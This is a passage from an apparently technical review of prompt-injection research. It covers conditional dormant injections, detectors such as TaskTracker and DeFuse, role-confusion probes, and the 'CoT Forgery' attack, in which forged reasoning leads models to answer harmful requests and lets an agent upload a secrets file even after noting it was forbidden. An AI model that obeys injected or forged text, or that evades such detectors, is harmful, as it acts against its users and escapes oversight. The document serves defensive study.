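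A separate benchmark suggests that the effect varies a lot between models. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in one interaction and triggered them in the next. When the text stayed in the session's context, the attack success rate averaged 27.0% across seven models, compared with 8.8% for attacks within a single interaction. The rate rose from 17.9% to 74.1% for DeepSeek-R1 but fell from 3.7% to 0.0% for GPT-5.4.

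### Why the text can act later

The software running a chat model carries the full conversation history unchanged into each new round, as Bai and colleagues describe for coding agents. A supplier's email from an earlier round is therefore still in the input when the user says "thanks", and every new token can attend to it.

If everything before the injected line stays the same, the line has the same hidden states at the second turn as at the first, but new tokens now follow it. To illustrate with invented numbers, an attention head might put 0.02 of its weight on the line while the assistant writes its summary, and 0.4 after "thanks" arrives and matches the condition. Szczepaniak and colleagues did not measure attention. The architecture guarantees that the line is available, but it doesn't determine which heads use it.

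Their results also fit two accounts of the first turn. The model might form something like a pending plan and store it in the hidden states of later tokens. Or it might do little with the instruction until the trigger arrives, and then in effect look it up. One could test this by removing the injected line after the first turn, keeping the hidden states of the tokens that followed it, and then sending the trigger. If the agent still forwarded the invoice, those hidden states must have contained the instruction.

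Holding an instruction for later is also an ordinary and useful ability, as when a user asks an assistant to do something at nine o'clock or when a reply comes in. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested this ability over a simulated week of errands and found it unreliable, with a best score of 65.1% on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken actions. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that models comply less with a held instruction as their other work gets harder. *TriggerBench* (2026) has a structure similar to the attack's but a helpful purpose. A user mentions something early on, unrelated turns follow, and a later remark makes it matter, as when someone arrives at their destination with a cello still in the car. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), performance on that benchmark degrades severely as the context grows.

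A dormant injection may fade in a long session. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested only two turns. Li and colleagues tested up to 20 interactions, and success in session context fell from 62.7% to 40.7%, but they planted false information rather than instructions. A model that gets better at carrying out its user's deferred requests might also become more likely to carry out an attacker's.

Starting a new conversation removes injected text from the context, but the text can return if the agent has saved it elsewhere. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) studies this case by clearing the conversation history between sessions, so the instruction can return only through the agent's memory store.

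### Training and detection

Meta-SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama whose developers used preference training, which rewards one response over another, to make it ignore instructions in data. In 2,002 paired runs, the plain order succeeded 18.7% of the time against the undefended model and never against SecAlign. The conditional version still succeeded 11.8% of the time against SecAlign, always at the trigger turn. Szczepaniak and colleagues point out that by then the instruction is part of the conversation history and the newest message comes from the trusted user. The training was based on the model's immediate response to the text, and a model can respond correctly at that point without discarding the instruction. Further training on 1,200 two-turn examples lowered the rate only to 9.6%, and training for longer raised it slightly.

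The team therefore favours detecting the injected text when it arrives. They took logs from an undefended agent, against which the conditional attack succeeded 34.3% of the time, and calculated how many attacks would still have succeeded if a detector had blocked everything it flagged. They set the thresholds to flag about 1% of harmless tool results, except in the last row.

| Detector | What it reads | Attack success, as released | Attack success, trained on conditional attacks |
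|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Text | 22.7% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | Text | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | Hidden states | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| DeFuse | Text | not applicable | 25.8% |
| DeFuse, 5% false alarms allowed | Text | not applicable | 3.0% |

PIShield is a linear probe on the hidden states of a small separate model. Its apparently worse result after retraining, 29.2%, probably reflects a mismatch in text length, because the team fitted the new probe to texts cut off at 256 tokens and then ran it on much longer ones. On the kind of text it was fitted to, the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.9996. It also wrongly flagged only 0.3% of harmless Wikipedia passages, while the two retrained text classifiers flagged 39% and 47%.

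DeFuse is the team's own detector. It slides a 15-word window along the text, five words at a time, scores each window with a simple classifier of word features, and takes the highest score as the document's score. It takes about a millisecond per document and has an AUROC of 0.9994, yet it missed most attacks when limited to 1% false alarms. Many harmless tool results scored almost exactly as high as the attacks, so a threshold high enough to let them through also let through most attacks. Allowing 5% false alarms fixed this, but an agent that read 20 harmless tool results would then have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms were independent. The team worked from logs, so it didn't measure how well the agent would have done its job with that many interruptions.

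Taking the highest score also penalises long documents. If each window has a chance p of a false alarm, and the windows are independent, a document with N windows has a chance of

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each window has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a 2,000-word document with 402 windows would raise at least one 98% of the time, so the threshold has to rise with document length. DeFuse caught 88% of attacks built from phrases it had not seen in training, with a 4.7% false-alarm rate, but the team did not test it against an attacker who rewords the condition to avoid detection.

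### Testing later turns

A dormant instruction may not show up in token counts from the first turn, since the model might do almost no extra work until the trigger arrives, so a tester has to continue the conversation. The tester can save the conversation just after the agent reads the document, then branch from that point with many different next messages, such as thanks, a new task or a change of subject. Running the same branches without the injected line would show which later actions that line caused, though only for the triggers tried.

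*AgentSentry* (2026) describes a way to connect a later action to an earlier tool result while the agent is working. The system runs a probe to see what action the tool result prompts, then checks whether the action disappears when the tool result is cleaned. If it does, and the action has real consequences, the system stores the action for a limited number of steps and raises an alarm if the agent proposes it again. This suits attacks whose intended action shows up in the probe well before the agent tries to carry it out. If an injected instruction prompts no action until the user says "thanks", the probe would probably find nothing to store.

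## TaskTracker: comparing activations before and after a document is read

An injection may change a model's hidden states as soon as the model reads it, even if the model ignores it or it only takes effect after a trigger. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues ran the first large test of this idea in *Get my drift?* (2024; conference version April 2025). They used a detector they named TaskTracker, with six models and more than 800,000 training examples.

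Abdelnabi and colleagues use the term task drift for any departure from the user's instructions that outside text causes. The text doesn't have to ask for anything harmful. If the supplier's email gets the assistant to add a limerick to its summary, that counts as task drift, because the supplier isn't entitled to give the assistant tasks. The researchers thought that defining what an instruction is, or which ones are malicious, would be too error-prone, so they looked at how the model reacts to the text instead.

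### Subtracting one reading from another

The model first processes the user's request without the document, and TaskTracker records the last token's hidden state at each layer. The model then processes the request followed by the document, and TaskTracker records the last token's hidden state again. The difference between the two is called the activation delta. At layer l it is

Δ = h(u + d) − h(u)

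where u is the user's request, d is the document and h is the last token's hidden state at that layer. The last token is a convenient place to look because it can draw on everything before it.

Here is the email example with invented three-number hidden states. The probe has weights (1, 2, −1) and a constant of −1.

| What the model has read | Hidden state | Delta | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
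| The user's request | (0.2, 0.5, −0.1) | | |
| The request and a clean email | (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.33 |
| The request and the email with the injected line | (0.5, 1.4, −0.6) | (0.3, 0.9, −0.5) | 0.83 |

The clean email also changes the hidden state because it adds information about a delivery date. The probe therefore has to learn which changes accompany an injected instruction. Subtracting the activations recorded before the model read the email removes much of what depends on the user's request, so the same probe can work whether the user wants a summary or a translation.

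In most of the experiments, both readings ended with the same extra text, which told the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. The model never wrote the list, because TaskTracker takes the hidden state just before the first output token. (When the team did let models write it, they often gave vague answers or made up tasks.)

Because this extra text asks the model to list its requests, it may make the model look for instructions more than it would when only writing a summary. The team therefore repeated the test on Mistral 7B without the extra text, and a linear probe still reached an AUROC of 0.999 at layer 15. This result covers only one model, but it suggests that the trace also appears in ordinary reading. Without the extra text, the detector also adds almost no computation, because the model already computes both hidden states as it processes the input.

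### The two classifiers

The simpler classifier is a linear probe, fitted by logistic regression to the deltas at a single layer.

The other uses metric learning, which trains a small network to place similar things close together. The network, E, turns the hidden states from several layers into a list of 1,024 numbers. Training pulls the request alone towards the request with a clean document, and pushes it away from the request with an injected one. The loss for each set of three is

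max(0, ‖E(u) − E(clean)‖² − ‖E(u) − E(injected)‖² + 0.3)

If the squared distances are 0.2 to the clean case and 1.3 to the injected case, the sum is −0.8, so the loss is zero and the network doesn't change. If they are 0.2 and 0.4, the loss is 0.1 and training adjusts the network. After training, TaskTracker flags any document whose distance from the request is too large.

The distance can also help locate an injection. When the team fed documents to Mixtral 8x7B a word at a time, the distance started to rise at the injected instruction and kept rising as the model read more of it.

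### Training on harmless tasks, testing on attacks

Each training example paired a short passage from SQuAD with a user's task, such as answering a question about the passage or translating it. The team left 418,110 examples clean and planted a second task at the start, middle or end of the passage in the same number of others. Each planted task began with a build-up sentence written by GPT-4, followed by a trivia question or some other everyday instruction. The team deliberately left out jailbreaks and malicious requests.

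The test set had 31,134 examples of each kind. Its injected tasks came from sources absent from the probes' training data: coding exercises, harmful requests from two safety datasets, and jailbreak prompts. The build-up sentences now included typical attack phrases such as "ignore previous prompts".

The team took the clean test passages from HotPotQA, a dataset whose entries usually run to several paragraphs, to guard against the probe detecting only length.

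These are the AUROC figures. The last column gives the best result from metric learning, where the paper reports one.

| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 | Metric learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.724 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.738 | 0.955 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.972 | 0.987 |
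| Phi-3 14B | 0.616 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.996 | |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.829 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.668 | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

The linear probe did at least as well as the trained network on every model with figures for both. Llama-3 70B's score fell to 0.933 by the last of its 80 layers.

The near-perfect figures depend partly on the test documents, which were fairly plain. TaskTracker's AUROC fell to 0.934 on a private set of about 13,000 harder cases, which included very long documents, several languages, code and synthetic emails. A proprietary text classifier trained on similar material scored 0.959. TaskTracker reached 0.989 when trained on the same data as the classifier.

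### When the model doesn't carry out the injected task

TaskTracker's labels mark presence, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the probe can predict compliance.

To see what happened when the attack failed, the team ran the injected examples normally and had GPT-4 sort the responses into those that carried out the injected task, refused it, or didn't mention it. The average distances in the three groups were comparable. In one of the printed examples, the model answered a question about network packets and didn't mention an injected request to list the even numbers up to 10.

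This is fairly good evidence that an injected instruction leaves a trace even when the output shows none, though a trace alone doesn't establish influence. The evidence is somewhat loose because the distances came from runs with the extra text about listing requests and the responses from runs without it, so they don't describe the same computation. The team also generated only one response per example, so some of the ignored injections might have succeeded on another try.

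Abdelnabi and colleagues consider it an advantage that the detector works whether or not the attack succeeds. This helps someone who wants to block a suspicious email, but the detector doesn't show whether the invoice has gone to the stranger.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* (2026) uses a probe to distinguish a model that is executing its original task from one that is executing an injected task. Suppose the assistant is asked twice to summarize the supplier's email, which contains an injected line telling it to forward the invoice. It writes the summary on one run and forwards the invoice on the other. TaskTracker's labels put both runs in the same class because the injected line is present in both, but the instruction-overwrite probe has to separate them.

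The overwrite signal was consistent across models, injection templates and payloads. A single steering direction derived from it made models follow the original instruction more often and significantly reduced successful overwrites, which is evidence that the direction influences this behaviour. The TaskTracker study didn't intervene on the deltas, so it shows only a correlation between them and task drift.

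Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found that signs of an attack appear in earlier layers than the decision to obey it. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a linear probe could tell attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. The team then took runs in which the model obeyed an attack and, one layer at a time, replaced the last input token's hidden state with the average from runs in which it resisted. This made little difference up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about nine in ten of the runs.

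The attacks in that experiment might have differed in wording as well as outcome, so Wen and colleagues also used prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted. The replacement at layer 24 raised the chance of resisting from 0.57 to 0.93, while a random vector of the same size lowered it to 0.15. Activations at an early layer can therefore clearly indicate an attack but have almost no effect on whether the model obeys. However, most of these prompts were direct injections. When the team put the instructions in retrieved documents, the replacement worked no better than a random vector (43.3% for both), so the finding may not apply to the supplier's email.

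### Attackers who know about the detector

Abdelnabi and colleagues wrote two injections to get past TaskTracker. In one, they told the model that its new instructions were top secret and that it must never mention them. In the other, they presented the injected task as a necessary step towards completing the user's task. Neither worked. In Llama-3 8B, their average distances were 1.40 and 1.18, compared with 1.30 for ordinary injections and 0.20 for clean documents.

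A public contest soon gave TaskTracker a harder test than two fixed wordings. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes how 839 participants tried to make an email assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. The organisers explained how each defence worked, gave feedback on every attempt and set no penalty for failing. In the level that required stealing a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 44% of the teams that took on TaskTracker eventually beat it, compared with 60% for a text classifier and 32% for a language model acting as a judge. Across all levels, the teams that beat TaskTracker failed an average of 159 times first, compared with 89 for the text classifier and 506 for the judge, though the numbers varied enormously between teams.

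The organisers later ran the detectors on 25,323 submissions from the first phase that had made the assistant call its email tool. TaskTracker caught 76.1% of them when it used Phi-3 14B, 88.1% with Phi-4 and 94.9% with Phi-3.5 MoE. The newer versions were added only in the second phase, so these attackers hadn't been trying to evade them, which may explain some of the improvement.

TaskTracker read a Phi model's hidden states even when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, whose activations the organisers couldn't see. The GPT-4o-mini results are therefore evidence about whether a second model's hidden states can reveal an attack, but they don't show what happened inside GPT-4o-mini.

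Evading detection seems to have made injections less effective. In the first phase, the assistant called the email tool in about 19% of the submissions that a defence had flagged, but in only 4% of those that got through. Abdelnabi and colleagues had suspected this in the earlier paper, reasoning that the model might not follow an instruction subtle enough to evade the detector. The true gap is probably smaller, because the contest figures pool all the defences and include harmless text that some participants submitted just to see how the defences responded.

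### Harmless text that looks like an instruction

Suppose the supplier's email asks the user to sign a form and return it by Friday. This instruction is meant for the user and isn't an attack, but its effect on the activations remains in the delta because it arrives with the email. TaskTracker might just be detecting any text that reads like an instruction.

The team tested part of this objection on Phi-3 3.8B. The injected passages told the model to answer a question, while the clean ones worked the same question into the text, as in "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?", followed by the answer. Probes on early layers barely separated the two, with AUROCs of 0.618 at layer 0 and 0.577 at layer 7. From layer 15 onward, the AUROCs were 0.989 or higher, so the later layers respond to more than the presence of a question. But the clean passages contained no requests, so the test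 can't rule out a probe that reacts to every request.

In a second control, which is a closer comparison, the team had Mixtral 8x7B summarise 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations. These contain many requests that the model should treat as data.

| Document and request | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary clean documents | 0.55 |
| Conversations, plain request for a summary | 1.15 |
| Conversations marked off with tags, with an order not to follow instructions in them | 1.03 |
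| Conversations marked off with tags, with a longer and more emphatic order | 0.54 |
| Documents with an injected task | 1.57 |

With a plain request, these harmless conversations fell more than halfway from the clean documents to the attacks, so the objection is at least partly right. The emphatic order brought the same conversations back to the clean level. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that TaskTracker detects instructions the model is likely to act on, rather than any text that looks like an instruction.

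That conclusion seems hard to reconcile with the researchers' other result, that injections the model carried out and injections it ignored had similar distances. Both could be true if the delta reflects whether the model interprets the text as a task addressed to it, and later processing determines whether it does the task. The researchers don't claim to know what the activations capture. They might encode the meaning of the tasks or just a change in the structure of the text. Fairly early layers already work well, which suggests structure.

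As a more practical test, the contest organisers ran TaskTracker on 1,000 ordinary office emails from the public archive of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Some contain requests such as "please send the report". TaskTracker wrongly flagged 4.0% of the emails with Phi-3 and 5.7% with Phi-4, close to the 5% limit the organisers had aimed for. These rates are much lower than those in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026), where standard agent probes flagged most harmless instructions. Unlike TaskTracker, those probes had no earlier reading of the same conversation to compare with. However, the Enron figures don't separate emails that contain a request from those that don't. If only one email in ten contained a request, and all the false alarms came from those, TaskTracker would have flagged around half of the harmless requests.

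## Role probes: how the model represents who is speaking

TaskTracker's measurements rise when a document contains text that the model may treat as a task, but they don't show who the task appears to come from. The source matters because an instruction to forward an invoice is legitimate if the user types it but an attack if it arrives in a supplier's email. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (ICML 2026), Ye and colleagues argue that models infer the source of text mostly from its style and much less from the tag around it. They call the resulting error role confusion.

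Earlier studies moved instructions from one role to another and found that the output often stayed the same. The model might not have represented the change of role, or it might have represented it but not used it.

The answer matters for defence. If an assistant ignores the supplier's order only because the order resembles attacks from training, it may obey a reworded version.

### The same passage in five sets of tags

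In real conversations, role and style are correlated. Text in user tags is full of questions and requests, while a model's private reasoning, also called its chain of thought or CoT, is full of analysis. If a role probe is built by labeling each token in these conversations with its role and fitting a classifier, it could score well just by detecting questions.

Ye and colleagues started with ordinary web text that belongs to no role. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens and put each one in five different sets of tags, so that the same words appeared as a system prompt, a user message, private reasoning, a visible answer and a tool result. Because the words are identical, any consistent difference between the five copies' hidden states must come from the tags.

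The probe could still have used position to distinguish roles, because in many models the visible answer follows the reasoning within a single turn. The team therefore put random filler of varying length before the answer passages and matching filler before the others. They fitted the probe only to the hidden states of the passages, excluding the tags.

At each layer, the probe gives a token one score per role and turns the scores into probabilities:

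P(role) = exp(score for that role) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all roles

If there were only three roles, scores of 2.0 for user, 0.5 for reasoning and −1.5 for tool would give probabilities of 80%, 18% and 2%. The team calls these probabilities the token's Userness, CoTness and Toolness. Most of their results come from a middle layer. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on web passages left out of its training data and also identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, even though it was trained on no conversations.

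This design keeps style out of the probe's training, but the probe can still respond to style. Suppose that reasoning tags add (1, 0) to a hidden state and a reasoning-like style adds (1, 3). A probe trained only on tags would learn to read the first number, so it would give both the same score, even though they differ in the second number, which the model might be using. Ye and colleagues describe tags and style as activating the same internal feature, but their footnote says more exactly that the two overlap when projected onto the probe's directions.

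### One conversation, tagged three ways

The first experiment used a short conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, how to grow tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, the user's messages 3% and the visible answers 5%.

The team then removed every tag and ran the same text through the model again. The reasoning still averaged 83% CoTness, even though the probe had learned only the effects of tags and so should have had little to detect. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside user tags, as if a user had typed all of it. The reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

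The tag made almost no difference to the probe's reading of this passage. However, this result comes from a single conversation, and gpt-oss-20b was a favourable model to test. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) note that every model they tested separated user text from assistant text well, but fewer had a clearly separable direction for reasoning. They found that direction especially clear in gpt-oss-20b.

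### User messages inside tool tags

An email assistant faces a different mismatch when text that sounds like a user's request arrives inside tool tags. To test this, Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations containing real user messages and had each of four models write its own replies, so that the assistant's text would be in its usual style. They measured the user messages first with correct tags and then with the whole conversation inside tool tags.

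| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | about 76% | 19.5% |

Style influenced the model's representation of role more than the tags did. Placing user messages inside tool tags lowered their Userness by only 3 to 12 points. If the tags had determined the role, Userness would have fallen to almost zero and Toolness would have risen to nearly 100%. Assistant-style text was even less affected, keeping between 85% and 98% of its "Assistantness" inside tool tags. This pattern held from the early layers onward.

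The test used whole conversations, so each user message appeared among other chat turns. An injected line in a supplier's email would instead appear near details like a delivery date and an invoice, which might lower its Userness. The test shows that tool tags alone don't stop text from registering as a user's, but it doesn't measure the Userness of a typical injection.

### Role confusion without an attacker

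Position was the strongest cue for system prompts. Ye and colleagues scrambled the turns of their conversations, removed the tags, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at the hundredth token. "Systemness" approached 100% for the untagged text at the start, then declined steadily along the sequence. The tagged system prompt scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it.

This may explain why long system prompts lose influence over a model and why swapping system and user tags often has no effect. The team tested the first explanation on 160 prompts in which the system and user messages conflicted. A classifier using the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a classifier using the number of tokens. That score is modest, and both experiments used only gpt-oss-20b, but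 the probe was not trained on any examples of conflicting instructions.

Models can also confuse roles in text they wrote themselves. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something in its answer that sounds like a user's command, then treats it as a real user request in a later turn. An agent that did this could in effect approve its own actions.

They also suggest that text with no command in it might shift a model's behaviour. For example, an enthusiastic product page might make a shopping agent more enthusiastic, and so more likely to recommend the product. In this report's terms, that would be influence without compliance, and a filter that looks for instructions would miss it. This is still mostly conjecture, supported by some early tests that the team describes only briefly.

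### Forged reasoning

A model normally acts on the conclusions of its own reasoning without re-examining them. If it identifies its reasoning by style, it might also trust an attacker's text that imitates that style. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack they call CoT Forgery, which adds a passage to a user message or web page. The passage imitates the style of the model's reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed.

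In tests of 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models, the requests alone and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the average success rate to about 60%, with rates ranging from 17% for the most resistant GPT-5 model to over 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%).

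The attack also worked through tool results. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden order to upload a file of secrets. With the order alone, the agent attempted the upload in 0% to 2% of runs, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it did so in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. In one run shown in the paper, the agent noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, then uploaded them anyway.

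To test whether style was responsible, the team had another model reword each forgery in plainer language while keeping its argument. The average success rate on the harmful requests fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the forgeries' average CoTness fell from 79% to 29%. The model's real reasoning averaged 68%, lower than the original forgeries, perhaps because the forgeries exaggerated its mannerisms.

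The team then changed one aspect of the style at a time:

| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns changed | 75% | 58% |
| One typical phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences made ordinary | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewording | 20% | 10% |

The two columns fall together, as the theory predicts. The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. The paper attributes them to gpt-oss-20b, but that model's success rate was over 80% in the main experiment, and the full rewording has 20% CoTness here and 29% elsewhere. Comparing rows is therefore more useful than relying on any single row.

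CoTness also predicted which attempts would succeed. When the 313 original forgeries and the 313 reworded ones were pooled and grouped by CoTness, success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. But the rewording had changed both CoTness and success, so the low groups must have consisted largely of reworded forgeries and the high groups of originals. A measure that only distinguished the two kinds of text would have produced a similar rise.

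Most leading closed models can now resist forged reasoning, according to Ye and colleagues. They think these models have learned to give less weight to reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, and still don't identify roles by their tags. They infer this from the models' behaviour, since outsiders can't run probes on closed models. If they're right, these models may also follow their own reasoning less faithfully, and people who read that reasoning to monitor them would learn less from it.

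### Commands that declare their own source

User messages have no single style to remove, so the team needed another way to vary Userness in ordinary injections. They found that plain statements about where text comes from also change the probe's reading. If the words just before a command attribute it to the user, the hidden states of the command's own tokens become more user-like, even though all the text is inside tool tags.

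Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around one fixed command to upload a secrets file. Some templates attributed the command to the user and others to a tool or the assistant, in various formats. The team placed them in Wikipedia pages that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise, and measured Userness only on the words of the command. Only 24% of the templates attributed the command to the user, but every template in the top 5% by Userness did.

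Across 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The role probe measures Userness while the model reads its input, and Gupta and Tembey later adapted the probe as a detector.

Perhaps templates that mention the user are simply better attacks, and Userness only shows which ones they are. The team checked this with a logistic regression that included both the Userness and the role each template declared:

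log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the template declares "user") − 0.64 (if it declares "tool")

For a template that declares "tool", raising Userness from 0.1 to 0.6 raises the predicted success rate from 10% to 69%. So Userness helps predict success even among templates that declare the same role, which differ largely in format. This is much stronger evidence than the pooled result for forged reasoning.

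If Userness stays at 0.1 and only the declared role changes from "tool" to "user", the equation's predicted rate rises from 10% to 33%, which fits the theory less well. Either Userness is an imperfect measure of how the model represents the source, or the declaration also raises compliance in some way that the probe doesn't detect.

### A replication with steering and patching

Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them), repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b using one consumer graphics card. The effects were in the same direction as in the original experiments, but their sizes differed and depended on the layer. Mogford accepted that the attack works and that the probes measure something real, but questioned whether role confusion *causes* the model to comply.

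The results so far fit two accounts. In one, style changes how the model represents the source of the text, and this makes the model comply. In the other, style changes the probe's reading and the model's compliance separately. CoTness could then predict compliance, but changing CoTness alone wouldn't affect it. Rewording a forgery can't decide between the accounts because it changes the style, which under either account can change both CoTness and compliance.

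Mogford therefore kept the text unchanged and steered the hidden states along the probe's reasoning direction, using 16 harmful questions, each with an original and a reworded forgery. Steering changed CoTness but barely affected the success rate. With both kinds of forgery steered to a CoTness of about 0.93, the originals succeeded 75% of the time and the reworded ones 25%. At first this looked like good evidence that CoTness tracks a forgery's success without causing it.

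Mogford then tested the method with a new steering direction, the difference between the hidden states of successful and refused attacks, which should have affected compliance if any direction could. Steering the reworded forgeries towards success lowered their success rate from 25% to 19%, and steering the originals towards refusal lowered theirs from 75% to 62%. With 16 questions, those are changes of one and two answers. The method apparently couldn't change the model's behaviour much in any direction, so its failure along the reasoning direction was weak evidence, and Mogford withdrew the earlier conclusion.

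The next attempt used activation patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with those from another. Putting the reworded forgery's hidden states into a run with the original cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. When Mogford replaced only the part that the role probe reads, amplified until it was large enough to have an effect, the result was again no different from a random change.

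Two further findings led Mogford to lean towards the thermometer interpretation, without claiming to have shown it. About 95% of the difference between the hidden states of the original and reworded forgeries was outside the directions the role probe reads. CoTness also no longer predicted success when Mogford analyzed the original and reworded forgeries separately.

The first finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can depend heavily on a small part of its hidden state, and rewording a paragraph changes many things unrelated to role. The second casts more doubt on the result for forged reasoning, because we would expect it if the pooled slope came mainly from mixing two kinds of text. Neither finding applies directly to the 212 templates, which all used the same command.

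### The authors' reply

Charles Ye, the paper's first author, replied under the username charlescye. He agreed that the directions the probes find are downstream measurements of how the model represents role and need not control its behaviour. He said the team had some promising steering results, but they were not robust. The paper's claim, he wrote, is that role confusion causes injections to succeed, which can be true even if steering along the probe's direction has no effect.

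Ye based the causal claim on instrumental variables, a method from economics. Researchers who can't set a cause directly look for something else that changes it and that affects the outcome only through that cause. Here the instrument is the template, which changes Userness while the command stays the same, and attack success changes with Userness. Compliance can't have caused Userness, because the model reads the command before it acts. A hidden common cause would have to vary with real role tags, respond to false declarations of role and affect compliance. Ye argued that anything that did all three would be role identity or a part of it.

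The argument is good, but it depends on a single internal factor causing both changes. A template could instead change the probe's reading and separately make the command more persuasive. The regression is consistent with this, since the declared role still predicted success when Userness was held constant. Ye conceded that the case is weaker for forged reasoning, because rewording changes many things at once. He suggested that CoTness doesn't predict success within one style because it varies too little there.

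### Steering from "tool" towards "user"

In July 2026, another team tried steering gpt-oss-20b again, using ordinary injections and a different way of finding the direction. They made two versions of a web page containing the same command to upload a secrets file. In one, the text before the command attributed it to a user, and in the other, to a tool. To find the direction, they averaged the command's hidden states at layer 11 in each version and subtracted the "tool" average from the "user" average. This vector measures how the hidden states changed between the two versions, whereas Mogford had steered along the probe's weights, which training selects because they classify well.

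The team added the vector while the model read commands attributed to a tool. A role probe three layers later showed Userness rising to nearly 100% when the added vector was less than half the size of the hidden state. As they increased the vector's strength, the attack success rate rose from near 0 to nearly 80%. Subtracting the vector from commands attributed to a user reduced the success rate to almost zero, which suggests a possible defence.

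They ran 50 attempts at each strength, so when the measured success rate is 80%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. As a control, they steered with a random vector, using 20 attempts at each strength, and the role vector raised success more than the random one did. The increase in success is better evidence than the decrease, because Mogford's patching showed that almost any large change can make an attack fail, whereas random damage is unlikely to make an agent find a file and upload it over several steps.

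This experiment changed the hidden states while keeping the wording the same, so it supplies the direct causal evidence that the original paper lacked. However, the cause may not be role alone. The agent obeyed commands attributed to a user far more often than those attributed to a tool, so the vector may also contain a more general signal to act on a piece of text. One could test this by building the vector from neutral web passages, which contain no commands, in real user and tool tags, and then adding it to an injected command.

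The test covered one model and one kind of harmful action, and it did not include forged reasoning. The team expected a vector based on differences between tags to have little effect on CoTness, because style had already affected CoTness more than the tags had. A vector based on the difference between original and reworded forgeries would also capture everything else that rewording changes, and the team considers finding a direction that isolates reasoning style an open problem.

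## The Jacobian lens: reading unspoken reactions to injected text

A linear probe detects only the property that researchers trained it to detect, so a role probe can show whether the supplier's order resembles a user's message to the model, but not whether the model represents the order as a forgery. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic described a more open-ended tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns a hidden state into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output, either immediately or later on. For one set of fabricated search results, the list included "fake" and "injection", although the model's answer never mentioned the results.

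### From a hidden state to a list of words

A model chooses its next token by multiplying the final layer's hidden state by a fixed matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Hidden states from the middle layers aren't yet in the right form for W_U. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U without converting them, which works fairly well in late layers but often produces meaningless fragments in earlier ones. The Jacobian lens translates the hidden state into the final layer's form before applying W_U.

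The translation comes from measuring cause and effect. Suppose one entry of a hidden state were slightly larger. The change would pass through the remaining layers and alter the final hidden states of that token and the tokens after it. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one number for each pair of an earlier entry and a final entry. The lens uses an average Jacobian for each layer:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

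Here h_ℓ,t is the hidden state of token t at layer ℓ, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer hidden state of token t′, which is either the same token or a later one. The fraction gives the effect of a very small change in the first on the second. E stands for the average over all such pairs of tokens and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. (In practice, the team usually measured effects on the next-to-last layer, because including the last one could add noise.)

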